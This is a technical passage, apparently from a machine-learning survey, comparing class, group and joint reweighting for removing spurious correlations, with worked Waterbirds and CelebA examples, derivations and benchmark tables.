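On the unbalanced data, the predictor outputs "waterbird" only when the feet are webbed and the background is water. On the class-balanced data, it outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water, regardless of the feet. On the jointly balanced data, it uses only the feet.

### Class balancing moves the threshold

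Class balancing replaces the prior odds with 1 and leaves the other two terms unchanged. It therefore multiplies all predicted odds by the same factor, P(0)/P(1), which is 3 in the example. The balanced odds exceed 1 exactly when the original probability exceeds P(1), so training on class-balanced data gives the same decisions as keeping the original predictor and lowering its threshold from 50% to 25%.

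This result is familiar from work on rare classes. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows that weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency is a special case of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's 2002 formula for adjusting predictions to new class frequencies. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) derives the threshold that turns a classifier optimised for unequal classes into the one that equal classes would have produced. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about limiting how many cases a classifier may flag. The limit and a change of prior both move the cutoff on the same likelihood ratio.

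For a linear model, the class prior affects only the constant added to every score. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives this for normally distributed features, where the optimal weights, including those on environmental features, do not depend on the class frequencies. Fitted models follow this pattern less exactly because their weights are estimated from a sample. In a simulation with logistic regression, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) found that reweighting the classes mainly shifted the constant and hardly changed the direction of the weights.

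Changing the threshold does not change the order in which a predictor ranks the images. On the unbalanced data, a bird without webbed feet on water gets 42.9%, and a bird with webbed feet on land gets 12.9%. A classifier based on the feet must reject the first and accept the second, which no single threshold can do because the first scores higher. Therefore, no class weights can produce that classifier in this example.

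The unbalanced predictor would classify every bird by its feet if the cutoff were 75% for pictures with water and 3.6% for pictures with land, which are the shares of waterbirds on those backgrounds in the training data. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that subtracting the logarithm of the cell's frequency, log P(y,z), from the score of each class maximises the average accuracy over cells. Class balancing subtracts only log P(y), which is the same on every background.

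### Group balancing cancels out

Group balancing gives every example a weight b(z). Among examples with the same image and the same background, this weight is a constant, so it cancels:

Q(y|x,z) = b(z) P(x,y,z) / Σ_y′ b(z) P(x,y′,z) = P(y|x,z)

If the image reveals the background, conditioning on Z adds nothing to conditioning on X. Then Q(y|x) = P(y|x), so the Bayes predictor is the same as for the unbalanced data.

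Balancing the backgrounds changes the individual terms, but the changes offset each other. In the example, it raises the share of waterbirds from 25% to 39.3%, so the prior term rises from −1.10 to −0.44. It also puts more landbirds on water, which lowers the confounder term for a water background from 2.20 to 1.53. The two terms add up to 1.10 both before and after balancing.

The same cancellation applies when someone balances the classes and groups in turn until both are even. The group factors drop out of the predictor, and the class factors shift its threshold.

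Group balancing does have an effect if the image reveals the background only imperfectly. The predictor must then average over the possible backgrounds, as Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) do in *Beyond Invariance*, and the weights change how likely each background is. Let λ = P(S|Z=1)/P(S|Z=0) measure how strongly the confounder features point to background 1. With group weights, the prior and the confounder features together contribute odds of

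[b(1)P(1,1)λ + b(0)P(1,0)] / [b(1)P(0,1)λ + b(0)P(0,0)]

where P(1,0) is the share of class 1 on background 0, and so on. The weights appear only as the ratio b(1)/b(0) multiplied by λ, so group balancing has the same effect as making every sign of background 1 stronger or weaker by a fixed factor.

It cannot remove the influence of those signs. The derivative of this expression with respect to λ has the same sign as

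P(1,1)P(0,0) − P(1,0)P(0,1)

which is zero only if the odds ratio is 1. Otherwise the predicted odds always move with λ. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) reaches the same conclusion in a setting where the confounder is the label of a second task. The optimal classifier for the first task depends on the second task's noisy features unless the two labels agree exactly half the time.

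Suppose the picture in the example contains only a hint of the background, such as a patch of blue, which indicates the correct background 80% of the time. A bird with webbed feet then has a 79% probability of being a waterbird if the hint suggests water and 32% if it suggests land. Group balancing raises these probabilities to 86% and 47%. The predictor still predicts "waterbird" only when the feet and the hint both point to a waterbird.

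### Accuracy in the four cells

With the background plainly visible again, the accuracies in the next table follow directly from the decisions. On unbalanced data, for instance, the predictor labels a bird a waterbird only when the image shows both webbed feet and water, so it recognises 80% of the waterbirds on water and none of those on land. The last three columns give the overall accuracy when waterbirds are still a quarter of the birds but the share of birds on their usual background changes.

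| Training data | Waterbird on water (1,1) | Waterbird on land (1,0) | Landbird on water (0,1) | Landbird on land (0,0) | Overall, 90% matched | Overall, 50% matched | Overall, 10% matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 80% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Group-balanced | 80% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| Class-balanced | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
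| Jointly balanced | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Class balancing makes the predictor more fragile in this example. Lowering the threshold to 25% makes it classify birds on water without webbed feet as waterbirds, and most of the additional waterbirds come from this group. However, it now also classifies every landbird on water as a waterbird. Accuracy is zero in two of the four cells, compared with one before.

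Class balancing still serves its usual purpose. On the training mixture, it raises accuracy on waterbirds from 72% to 90% and the average of the two class accuracies from 85% to 90%. Someone who checks only the accuracy for each class would see a clear improvement.

Joint balancing lowers accuracy on the training mixture by 11.5 percentage points, because the background is useful evidence as long as the association holds. The jointly balanced predictor is more accurate than the unbalanced one when fewer than about 57% of the birds are on their usual background. Whether joint balancing is worthwhile depends on how far the association is likely to shift.

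A simulation in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* is close to the class-balanced row. Its two classes are equally common, and a core feature matches the label 75% of the time. A second feature matches the label 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in another and 10% in the test set. A small neural network trained in the ordinary way averaged 9.9% accuracy on the test set over 100 runs, almost exactly what using the second feature alone would give. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that relate to the label in the same way in every training set, scored 74.9%.

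These results concern the best possible predictor, or a network close to it, and a model with a restricted form might behave differently. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a result that holds for any family of models. The setting is a mixture of two populations, each with balanced classes. The confounder always matches the label in the first population and never matches it in the second. If ρ ≥ ½ is the share of the first population, the correlation between label and confounder is 2ρ − 1.

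Let R₁(f) and R₂(f) be a model's risks in the two populations, and let f and g be the best models in the family for the shares ρ and ρ′, with ρ < ρ′. Since each model is the best for its own mixture,

ρR₁(f) + (1−ρ)R₂(f) ≤ ρR₁(g) + (1−ρ)R₂(g)

ρ′R₁(g) + (1−ρ′)R₂(g) ≤ ρ′R₁(f) + (1−ρ′)R₂(f)

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by ρ′ − ρ leaves

R₂(f) − R₁(f) ≤ R₂(g) − R₁(g)

If the classes stay balanced, a stronger correlation either widens the gap in risk between the unusual examples and the usual ones or leaves it unchanged.

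### The condition that fails

Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions that together make the Bayes predictor on balanced data risk-invariant and optimal under correlation shift:

- The core features are independent of Z given Y.
- The core features are sufficient for predicting Y, meaning that the rest of the image adds nothing: E[Y|X] = E[Y|C].

Balancing a single variable breaks the second condition. The paper's appendix incorrectly says that it breaks the first, but the paper is still correct to conclude that balancing classes or groups alone does not produce an invariant model.

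To see why, take any weights w(y,z) that depend only on the label and the confounder, scaled so that the weighted probabilities sum to one. The weighted distribution is Q(x,y,z) = w(y,z)P(x,y,z), and within a cell

Q(x|y,z) = w(y,z)P(x,y,z) / [w(y,z)P(y,z)] = P(x|y,z)

The weights change how often each cell occurs but not what its images look like. So Q(C|y,z) = P(C|y,z), and by the graph this equals P(C|y), which does not depend on z. C and Z therefore remain independent given Y under class balancing, group balancing and joint balancing. Schrouff and colleagues prove this for joint balancing, and their proof works for any weights that depend only on the cell. In the example, 80% of the waterbirds on each background have webbed feet, whatever the weights.

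Sufficiency is a different matter. For a visible confounder, the odds of class 1 under Q are

Q(1|C,z)/Q(0|C,z) = [P(C|1)/P(C|0)] × [Q(1,z)/Q(0,z)]

The core features are sufficient only if the last ratio is the same for every background, which means that label and confounder are independent under Q. Class and group weights cannot make them independent. In the class-balanced example, a bird with webbed feet has an 80% probability of being a waterbird. That probability is 97.3% if the background is water and 30.8% if it is land.

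The appendix's statement would be true without the words "given Y". In the class-balanced data, 74% of the birds on water have webbed feet, compared with 26% of those on land, but only because most birds on water are waterbirds. An engineer who compared the feet within each class would therefore find no association with the background, and could wrongly conclude that the balanced data were safe.

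The word "sufficient" can also be confusing because researchers use it in more than one sense. Makar and colleagues call the core features a sufficient statistic because the label affects the image only through them. This is a property of the graph, so it also holds in the unbalanced data. Sun and colleagues state the corresponding independence given Z, meaning that once we know the background, only the core features provide more information about the bird. Class balancing preserves this independence too, but the predictor can still infer the background from the image and use it.

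The two conditions are not necessary for risk invariance, so a failure of sufficiency does not by itself prove that the predictor's risk varies. For the logarithmic loss, however, the risk does vary if ω differs from 1, the confounder is visible and the core features leave some doubt about the label. When ω is greater than 1, the predicted probability of class 1 is higher on background 1 than on background 0 for every value of C that leaves such doubt. Within class 1, C has the same distribution on both backgrounds, so the expected loss is lower on background 1 and the predictor is not risk-invariant. When ω is less than 1, the expected loss is lower on background 0 instead. For the error rate, the cell risks can be equal even though the probabilities differ, because two different probabilities can lead to the same decision.

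### When balancing one variable is enough

If the label and confounder are already independent, their odds ratio is 1, the confounder term is zero, and class or group weights keep it at zero. *NeuronTune* (2025) analyzes a linear model trained on data where a parameter p sets the strength of the association, and shows that the optimal weight on the confounder features is zero at p = 0.5, where there is no association. Class balancing can correct for a rare class in such data without making the classifier depend on the confounder.

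**The confounder is not visible in the input.** If S looks the same whatever the value of Z, λ is always 1 and the predictor can't get any information about Z from S. However, a person's inability to see the confounder is weak evidence that a network can't detect it. Sun and colleagues cite work by Jabbour and others in which networks trained to recognise conditions such as pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to rely on features that predict a patient's demographics.

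**The core features outweigh the confounder.** In the version of the example with only a hint of the background, the hint matches the label for 74% of the birds in each class, and the feet match it for 80%. After class balancing, the classifier therefore follows the feet whenever the two disagree. A bird with webbed feet has a 92% probability of being a waterbird if the hint suggests water and 58% if it suggests land, so the classifier labels it a waterbird either way. The accuracy is 80% in all four cells, so class balancing alone has made the error rate invariant. On the unbalanced data, the low prior for waterbirds led the classifier to label a bird with webbed feet a landbird whenever the hint suggested land.

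The same thing happens with a plainly visible background if the association is weaker. With balanced classes and feet that indicate the correct class 80% of the time, the predictor follows the feet as long as fewer than 80% of birds are on their usual background. Above that point it follows the background, and the difference in error between unusual and usual pictures jumps from zero to 100 percentage points. Real core features usually vary by degrees, so there will usually be some borderline birds for which even weak evidence from the background determines the prediction. The error rate is then only approximately invariant. The predicted probabilities depend on the background in either case.

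When the core features determine the label, the core term is infinite, and no finite evidence from the background can outweigh it. The Bayes predictor therefore ignores the confounder, with or without balancing. Photographs of birds are probably close to this case, since an expert can identify most ducks on any background. If a network still relies on the background, that is because it was trained on finite data for a finite time.

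Makar and colleagues describe a common situation in which a robust predictor could in principle do as well as any other on the training distribution, but training in practice produces one that relies on the shortcut. Liu and colleagues summarise two reasons from earlier work by Nagarajan and others. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to learn an easy confounder first, and the model may take a long time to stop relying on it. Ordinary training also leads to equal safety margins for common and rare cells, although a robust classifier would need a larger margin on the rare ones.

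*Complexity Matters* quantifies the delay. Once a network has learned a confounder that matches the label with probability λ, it learns the core features at 4λ(1−λ) times the usual speed, which is 36% when λ is 0.9 and 19% when λ is 0.95. The network already fits the examples where the confounder matches the label fairly well, so they contribute little to further learning. Until it has learned the core features, the network is much like a Bayes predictor with noisy core features, and the confounder still influences its decisions. How much class weights help at that stage depends on the details of training, including how far the network overfits.

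In label shift, only the class frequencies change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. Months later it diagnoses 5% of patients with the disease, and the true share is probably higher, because the classifier learned from data in which pneumonia was rare. The disease looks the same on an X-ray, so P(X|Y) is unchanged and only the prior is out of date. The correct weight for each example is q(y)/p(y), the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. Even if the true share were only 5%, the odds of pneumonia would be about 53 times as high as before, so a patient whose X-ray once suggested a 10% probability would now have one of 85%.

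Class balancing is the right correction when the classes are equally common in use, or when the relative harm of the two kinds of error calls for the same threshold. Suppose half of the birds in the worked example are waterbirds, with 90% of each class still on its usual background. The class-balanced predictor is then right 90% of the time, the best possible result, while the unbalanced predictor is right 85% of the time and the jointly balanced one 80%. If waterbirds made up some other share, the class weights would have to match that share.

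This method assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, which correlation shift violates. When more waterbirds appear on land, the pictures of waterbirds change, and so does P(X|Y). Sun and colleagues recover a form of label shift by treating the pair (Y,Z) as the label, since P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. They estimate the new frequency of each pair from unlabelled images and adjust the predictions to match, which updates the evidence from the confounder rather than discarding it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses a different method to adapt to unlabelled test data. In its simulation with a 10% match rate, this raised accuracy to 89.2%, close to the 90% possible when a predictor accounts for the confounder now usually pointing to the wrong class.

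## Joint balancing and why it works

Class and group weights cannot make hair colour and gender independent in CelebA. Joint balancing can, because each cell gets its own weight.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose every example gets a weight w(y,z) that depends only on its cell. The cell's weighted share of the data is then w(y,z)P(y,z). We want this to equal P(y)P(z), the share that the cell would have if label and confounder were independent and every class and group kept its original size. Solving for the weight gives

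w(y,z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y,z)

The two requirements together fix the share of every cell, so no other cell weights meet both. The weights average to one because the products P(y)P(z) sum to one.

The weight is the number of examples expected under independence divided by the number observed. CelebA's 162,770 training portraits include 24,267 blond people and 68,261 men, so independence would give 24,267 × 68,261 / 162,770, or about 10,177 blond men. There are only 1,387, so each gets a weight of about 7.3.

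| | Portraits | Expected under independence | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14,090 | 0.62 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 10,177 | 7.34 |
| Women who are not blond | 71,629 | 80,419 | 1.12 |
| Men who are not blond | 66,874 | 58,084 | 0.87 |

Joint balancing gives a blond man 11.9 times the weight of a blond woman, and a non-blond man 0.77 times the weight of a non-blond woman. In the odds ratio of these weights, the factors P(y) and P(z) cancel, leaving 1/ω. Here that is 1/15.4, which exactly offsets the odds ratio of the data. The product of a class factor and a group factor always has an odds ratio of 1, so the joint weight is such a product only if the label and confounder were already independent.

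### Where the weight comes from

Fairness researchers used this weight before it appeared in work on shortcuts. The fairness toolkit AIF360 implements it as "reweighing" and credits a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders. They divided the expected frequency of each combination of sensitive attribute and class by its observed frequency, as in the table above. They wanted a classifier that gives favourable predictions to both groups equally often, which is a different criterion from risk invariance.

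Makar and colleagues brought the weight to shortcut removal in 2022, with a proof that it leads to the best risk-invariant predictor under the anti-causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues made it the general definition of a jointly balanced distribution (their Definition 1.1) and studied it under several causal graphs:

Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z) × P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z)

*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* describes a version of joint balancing that epidemiologists use to estimate the effect of a treatment or exposure. The propensity score, PS, is a person's probability of exposure given the confounders. Exposed people get the weight 1/PS and unexposed people 1/(1−PS), which removes the association between exposure and confounders. Stabilised weights are p/PS and (1−p)/(1−PS), where p is the overall probability of exposure.

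If we treat being blond as the exposure and gender as the only confounder, a man's propensity score is 1,387/68,261, or 2.03%. A blond man's stabilised weight is 14.9% divided by 2.03%, which is again 7.3. The two formulas agree because

P(y)/P(y|z) = P(y)P(z)/P(y,z) = P(z)/P(z|y)

The second equality means that either variable can be treated as the exposure with the same result. Without stabilisation, a blond man would get a weight of 49. Unstabilised weights also make hair colour and gender independent, but they give blond people half of the total weight, so they combine joint balancing with class balancing.

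Counting cells becomes impractical when the confounder has many values or is continuous, like age in days. *Permutation Weighting* (2019) instead estimates the ratio with a classifier, for treatments and covariates in causal inference. The method shuffles one variable across the examples, which preserves both marginals and destroys the association, then trains a classifier to distinguish the shuffled data from the original. If the two datasets are the same size, an example's weight is the classifier's odds that it came from the shuffled one. A shuffled copy of CelebA would contain about 10,177 blond men, so a well-trained classifier would give a blond man an 88% probability of being from the shuffled copy, or odds of 7.3.

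### The proof

Let C be the core features and S the confounder features, as before. Under the anti-causal graph, C depends only on the label and S only on the confounder, so within a cell

P(C,S|y,z) = P(C|y) P(S|z)

Joint balancing leaves the images within each cell unchanged and replaces P(y,z) by P(y)P(z). The balanced distribution is therefore

Q(C,S,y,z) = [P(C|y)P(y)] × [P(S|z)P(z)]

The first bracket contains only the label and the core features, and the second contains only the confounder and its features, so the two pairs are independent under Q. Class balancing does not make them independent, because its P(y,z) does not split into a factor for y and a factor for z.

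To find the Bayes predictor, we sum over z, since the predictor sees only the image. The second bracket becomes P(S), which is the same for every class and cancels:

Q(y|C,S) = P(C|y)P(y)P(S) / Σ_y′ P(C|y′)P(y′)P(S) = P(y|C)

The predictor's output depends only on the core features and equals the label's probability given those features in the original data.

Any such predictor passes the cell-risk test for invariance, because the core features do not depend on the confounder within a class. **Under the anti-causal graph, the best predictor on jointly balanced data uses only the core features, and its risk is the same under every correlation shift.**

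It remains to show that no risk-invariant predictor has lower risk than f. Q is one of the distributions that a correlation shift can produce, the one in which P′(z|y) = P(z). Since f has the lowest possible risk on Q, any other risk-invariant predictor g has at least as high a risk there. Neither risk changes under a correlation shift, so g cannot have lower risk than f on any distribution that such a shift can produce. This is Proposition 1 of Makar and colleagues, who assume that the image determines the core features exactly. That assumption would fail if, for example, splashing water hid a bird's feet.

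Schrouff and colleagues reach the result in two stages. Their Proposition 4.2 starts from the two conditions on the balanced data described earlier. Corollary 4.3 replaces these with conditions on the original data, which an engineer can compare with a causal graph before balancing anything. The core features must be independent of Z given Y, and the rest of the image must be independent of both the label and the core features given Z. (The corollary's proof ends by calling the core features sufficient in the original data, but its algebra shows this for the balanced data.)

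Proposition 4.2 is also too strong. Under it, f is optimal on every distribution in the family, which by the paper's definition means that f has the lowest risk of all predictors on each one. The bird example is a counterexample, since the unbalanced predictor was right 91.5% of the time on the training mixture and the jointly balanced one only 80%. The proof doesn't account for the fact that a predictor that uses the background can have a lower risk on some P′ than on Q.

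Still, no predictor, invariant or not, has a lower worst-case risk across the family than f. The worst-case risk of any predictor g is at least its risk on Q, which is at least the risk of f on Q, and f has that same risk everywhere in the family. Joint balancing is therefore the right choice for someone who has no idea how the association will change and wants to limit the worst case.

### Fairness on the balanced data

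Schrouff and colleagues prove that, on jointly balanced data, the core features satisfy three fairness criteria at once. The features are independent of the confounder, both overall (demographic parity) and within each class (equalized odds), and once they are known, the confounder gives no further information about the label (predictive parity). These criteria normally conflict, but here all three follow from the independence of the two brackets in the proof.

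Of the properties that a classifier shows on jointly balanced data, only equalized odds still holds on the original data. A perfect hair-colour classifier would label 24.2% of the women in CelebA and 2.0% of the men as blond, because those are the true shares. On jointly balanced portraits, it would label equal shares of women and men as blond, which could give the impression that it predicts blond hair equally often for both groups in ordinary use. Risk invariance is therefore not enough for the goal of Kamiran and Calders, which is equal rates of favourable predictions in ordinary use.

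### Every cell must contain examples

The weight divides by P(y,z), so it is undefined for an empty cell, which is another reason to require overlap. Causal inference has the same requirement, called positivity. For exposures that change over time, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* states that people with every possible history must have some chance of receiving each level of exposure at each visit.

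If CelebA had no blond men, no positive weights on the other three cells could make hair colour and gender independent.

A nearly empty cell is also a problem. Suppose CelebA had 14 blond men instead of 1,387. Each would need a weight of about 678, and together they would make up 5.9% of the weighted data. The trained classifier would then depend heavily on how those 14 people happened to look. The formula does not account for this, and the weighted table of counts would still show perfect independence.

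### Variants and their class priors

Independence does not require the original marginals. For any class shares q(y) and group shares r(z), the weight

q(y)r(z) / P(y,z)

makes label and confounder independent. It equals the joint weight times a class factor, q(y)/P(y), and a group factor, r(z)/P(z). Those factors could not remove the association, but once the joint weight has removed it, they cannot bring it back. An engineer can therefore balance the classes safely after balancing jointly.

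In equal-cell balancing, all q(y) are equal and all r(z) are equal. In CelebA, this raises a blond man's weight from 7.3 to 29.3, because class balancing multiplies it by 3.35 and group balancing by 1.19. Schrouff and colleagues list equal-cell sampling among the ways to implement their Definition 1.1, but it fits the definition only if the classes and groups were already even.

Under the anti-causal graph, all these variants lead to predictors that use only core features. The group shares r(z) drop out of the prediction, and the class shares set the prior:

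log-odds = log [P(C|1)/P(C|0)] + log [q(1)/q(0)]

Equal-cell weights thus multiply the odds of "blond" by 5.7 compared with joint weights. The predictor is still risk-invariant, but its overall risk is generally higher when only 15% of the people it is used on are blond. Equal-cell weights are the better choice when mistakes on the two classes should count equally, however common each class is, as in a test that averages accuracy over the four cells.

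The joint weight can also correct predictions instead of data. For any cell weights, Bayes' rule gives

Q(y|x,z) ∝ w(y,z) P(y|x,z)

A model that has learned P(y|x,z) from unbalanced data therefore needs only log w(y,z) added to each class score. In CelebA, this multiplies the odds of "blond" by 8.4 for men and by 0.55 for women. Unlike training on balanced data, this correction requires knowing or inferring the confounder for each new image. The logit correction by Liu and colleagues, which subtracts log P(y,z), is equivalent to this adjustment followed by class balancing.

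### Balancing by discarding examples

Subsampling can produce the same distributions as the weights. To match the joint distribution, we keep all 1,387 blond men and remove portraits from the other cells until the proportions are right, which leaves 22,184 portraits. Equal-cell subsampling reduces every cell to 1,387 portraits, for a total of 5,548.

Both procedures discard more than independence requires, because they also fix the marginals. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, start from the observation that it is enough for P(z|y) to be the same in every class. If it is, then

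P(z) = Σ_y P(z|y)P(y) = P(z|y)

and Bayes' rule gives P(y|z) = P(y). Their method makes one subset of the data for each class. It keeps all of that class and as many examples of the others as possible, subject to every class having the same mix of groups. A linear program finds the numbers to keep. If the class to imitate has group shares P(z|c), the solution for another class c′ is to keep

min over z of n(c′,z)/P(z|c)

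examples, where n(c′,z) is the size of the cell.

For CelebA this gives two subsets. One keeps all non-blond people and cuts the blond women from 22,880 to about 1,486. The other keeps all blond people and cuts the non-blond men from 66,874 to about 4,342. The table compares these subsets with the other schemes.

| Scheme | Portraits kept | Share kept | Blond people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, original marginals | 22,184 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 41.9% |
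| Subsampling, equal cells | 5,548 | 3.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal P(Z\|Y), all non-blond people kept | 141,376 | 86.9% | 2.0% | 48.3% |
| Equal P(Z\|Y), all blond people kept | 100,238 | 61.6% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The third scheme keeps 86.9% of the data but only 2,873 of the 24,267 blond people, which makes a rare class much rarer. A classifier trained on that subset alone would need a much lower threshold, or class weights, before it recognised many blond people.

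Qraitem and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they trained on one subset at a time, on a version of CelebA with a stronger association. Training on one subset gave 91.5% accuracy on the class it kept whole and 90.3% on the other class. Training on the second subset gave 96.5% on the class it kept whole and 82.2% on the other. A change in the class prior would have this effect, but the subsets also differ in size and in their mix of men and women.

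The full method uses both subsets. It trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class on top of shared features, so that every portrait contributes. The outputs come from different class mixes, so their scores are not comparable. A final layer therefore learns to classify from the finished features, using the original data. This restores the original prior but also exposes the final layer to the original association, so the step is safe only if the features no longer reveal gender. The researchers recommend equalising the cells for this step. Doing so slightly improved the results on CelebA, and they suspect this is because the layer had relearned some of the bias.

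They also tested how closely the classes' group mixes need to match, and full equality worked best. When they equalised the mixes only partly, accuracy in the underrepresented cells fell much faster than the average over cells. The method still needs examples in every cell. If there were no blond men, the subset that keeps all blond people would contain only women. Hair colour and gender would be independent there only because gender never varied, so training on that subset would guarantee nothing about men.

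### How much precision the weights cost

Weighting discards nothing, but uneven weights make estimates less precise. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same variance:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The formula assumes that the loss varies equally in every cell. The next table gives the result for CelebA with four choices of marginals, all of which make hair colour and gender independent.

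| Marginals after weighting | Weight of a blond man | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Both original (joint weights) | 7.3 | 73% |
| Genders even, classes original | 8.7 | 65% |
| Classes even, genders original | 24.6 | 17% |
| Both even (equal-cell weights) | 29.3 | 12% |

Removing the association reduces the effective sample size by 27%. Equal-cell weights reduce it further, mostly because they also balance the classes and only 15% of the portraits show blond people. The third row corresponds to inverse-probability weights without stabilisation. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations* notes that researchers usually prefer stabilised weights for their lower variance. In classification, though, stabilising also changes the class prior, so the choice should depend on which prior is appropriate as well as on precision.

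Joint balancing reduces the effective sample size more when the class and confounder are more strongly associated. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a joint weight of 14.7, and the effective sample size is 25% of the actual one, compared with 14% for equal-cell weights. In the imagined CelebA with 14 blond men, joint balancing would reduce it to 2.5%.

Makar and colleagues derive a bound for linear models that contains the same quantities. It limits how far the risk under independence can exceed the weighted risk on the training data. One term grows with the largest weight divided by n, the number of examples, and another with the square root of the average squared weight divided by n. In CelebA, the largest weight is 7.3 and the average squared weight is 1.38, so the effective sample size is n/1.38, or 73% of n. Makar and colleagues conclude that weighting alone removes the dependence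 on the shortcut given unlimited data but has high variance in practice, and they add a penalty to reduce the variance.

Every scheme has the same 1,387 portraits of blond men to learn from, a scarcity that no overall percentage can show. A large weight only makes a network fit those portraits more closely, which risks overfitting. Subsampling avoids large weights but leaves less data on everyone else. Qraitem and colleagues measured the effect of losing data by keeping only a quarter of the examples their method normally retains. The average accuracy over cells fell from 90.8% to 89.9% on CelebA and from 79.7% to 76.7% on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs where the task was to predict gender with age as the confounder.

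## Experiments comparing single-variable and joint balancing

The algebra so far describes the best possible predictor, but a network trained on a finite sample could behave differently. A simple test is to train on data with equally sized classes and equally sized groups, but in which class and group are still associated. Balancing either variable alone changes almost nothing in this data, so a network that learns to rely on the confounder from it would also do so after class or group balancing.

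### Even marginals with a strong association

Schrouff and colleagues built such a dataset from the handwritten digits in MNIST, and trained a network to decide whether a digit was below 5. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones, and blue for the rest. Each class makes up about half of the 30,000 training images, and about 52.5% of the images have red noise. Group balancing would therefore give red images a weight of 0.95 and blue ones 1.05, and class weights would be about as close to 1. The odds ratio between colour and label is 171, and predicting the label from colour alone would be right for 92.5% of the images. Reading every digit correctly would be right for 98%, because the researchers deliberately mislabelled 2% of the images.

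They trained some small networks on these data and others on a jointly balanced version, then tested both sets of networks on images in which colour and label were independent.

| | Original data | Jointly balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's own training distribution | 93.7% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy with colour and label independent | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 38.0% | 83.6% |
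| Gap in average output between colours, within a class | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy of recovering the colour from the network's last hidden layer | 99.6% | 48.6% |

The first network was barely more accurate on its training distribution than a classifier using only colour would have been. Its two overall accuracies imply that it was right on about 98% of the digits with their usual colour and about 46% of the others. After joint balancing, a classifier trained to predict colour from the network's internal features did no better than chance. However, the jointly balanced network would probably score about 88% on the original mixture too, roughly six points below the first network.

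The paper's formula for worst-group accuracy conditions on colour alone, but the reported figures only make sense for class-colour cells. Both colours are equally common in the test images, so if accuracy were 38.0% on one colour, it would have to be about 105% on the other to give the average of 71.7%.

Schrouff and colleagues did not run a separate class-balanced version of this experiment, and the data gave them little reason to. They did compare class and joint balancing on Amazon reviews, where joint balancing also gave higher worst-group accuracy, though it lowered overall accuracy.

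In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of balancing variable on four datasets. These included chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was a pacemaker, and online comments, where the label was toxicity and the confounder was gender. The classes were balanced, and so were the confounder groups, but the label and confounder were associated. The researchers measured how far the resampled training data diverged from data without the association. The divergence was 0.527 when they resampled by the label alone or by the confounder alone, and 0.113 when they resampled by both.

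Resampling worked well with subgroups defined by both variables, and so did group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which repeatedly shifts weight towards the subgroups with the highest loss. But Alloula and colleagues also tried training a separate classifier for each subgroup, and this worked better when the subgroups were defined by the confounder alone. This fits the algebra, because among patients who all have pacemakers, a pacemaker does not help predict the disease, so a classifier trained only on them gains nothing by detecting one. Splitting by both variables would give each classifier examples of only one class, so it could not learn to tell the classes apart.

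Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the strength of the association while keeping the classes even and the amount of data constant, so any change in performance comes from the association and not from class imbalance. In each class, they set the smaller cell to between 5% and 100% of the size of the larger one, which for Waterbirds takes the odds ratio from 400 down to 1. They trained networks at each of these cell-size ratios, and also retrained only the last layer of a finished network on separate data. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the cells were more balanced in the new data than in the original training data, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced.

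The exception was MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the cells approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best training mixture for MultiNLI contains more examples from the larger cells.

### Results on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared class balancing with equal-cell balancing on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they trained five times with each of 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They reported test results for the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They did not test balancing on the confounder alone.

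| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Equal-cell reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Equal-cell subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
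| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

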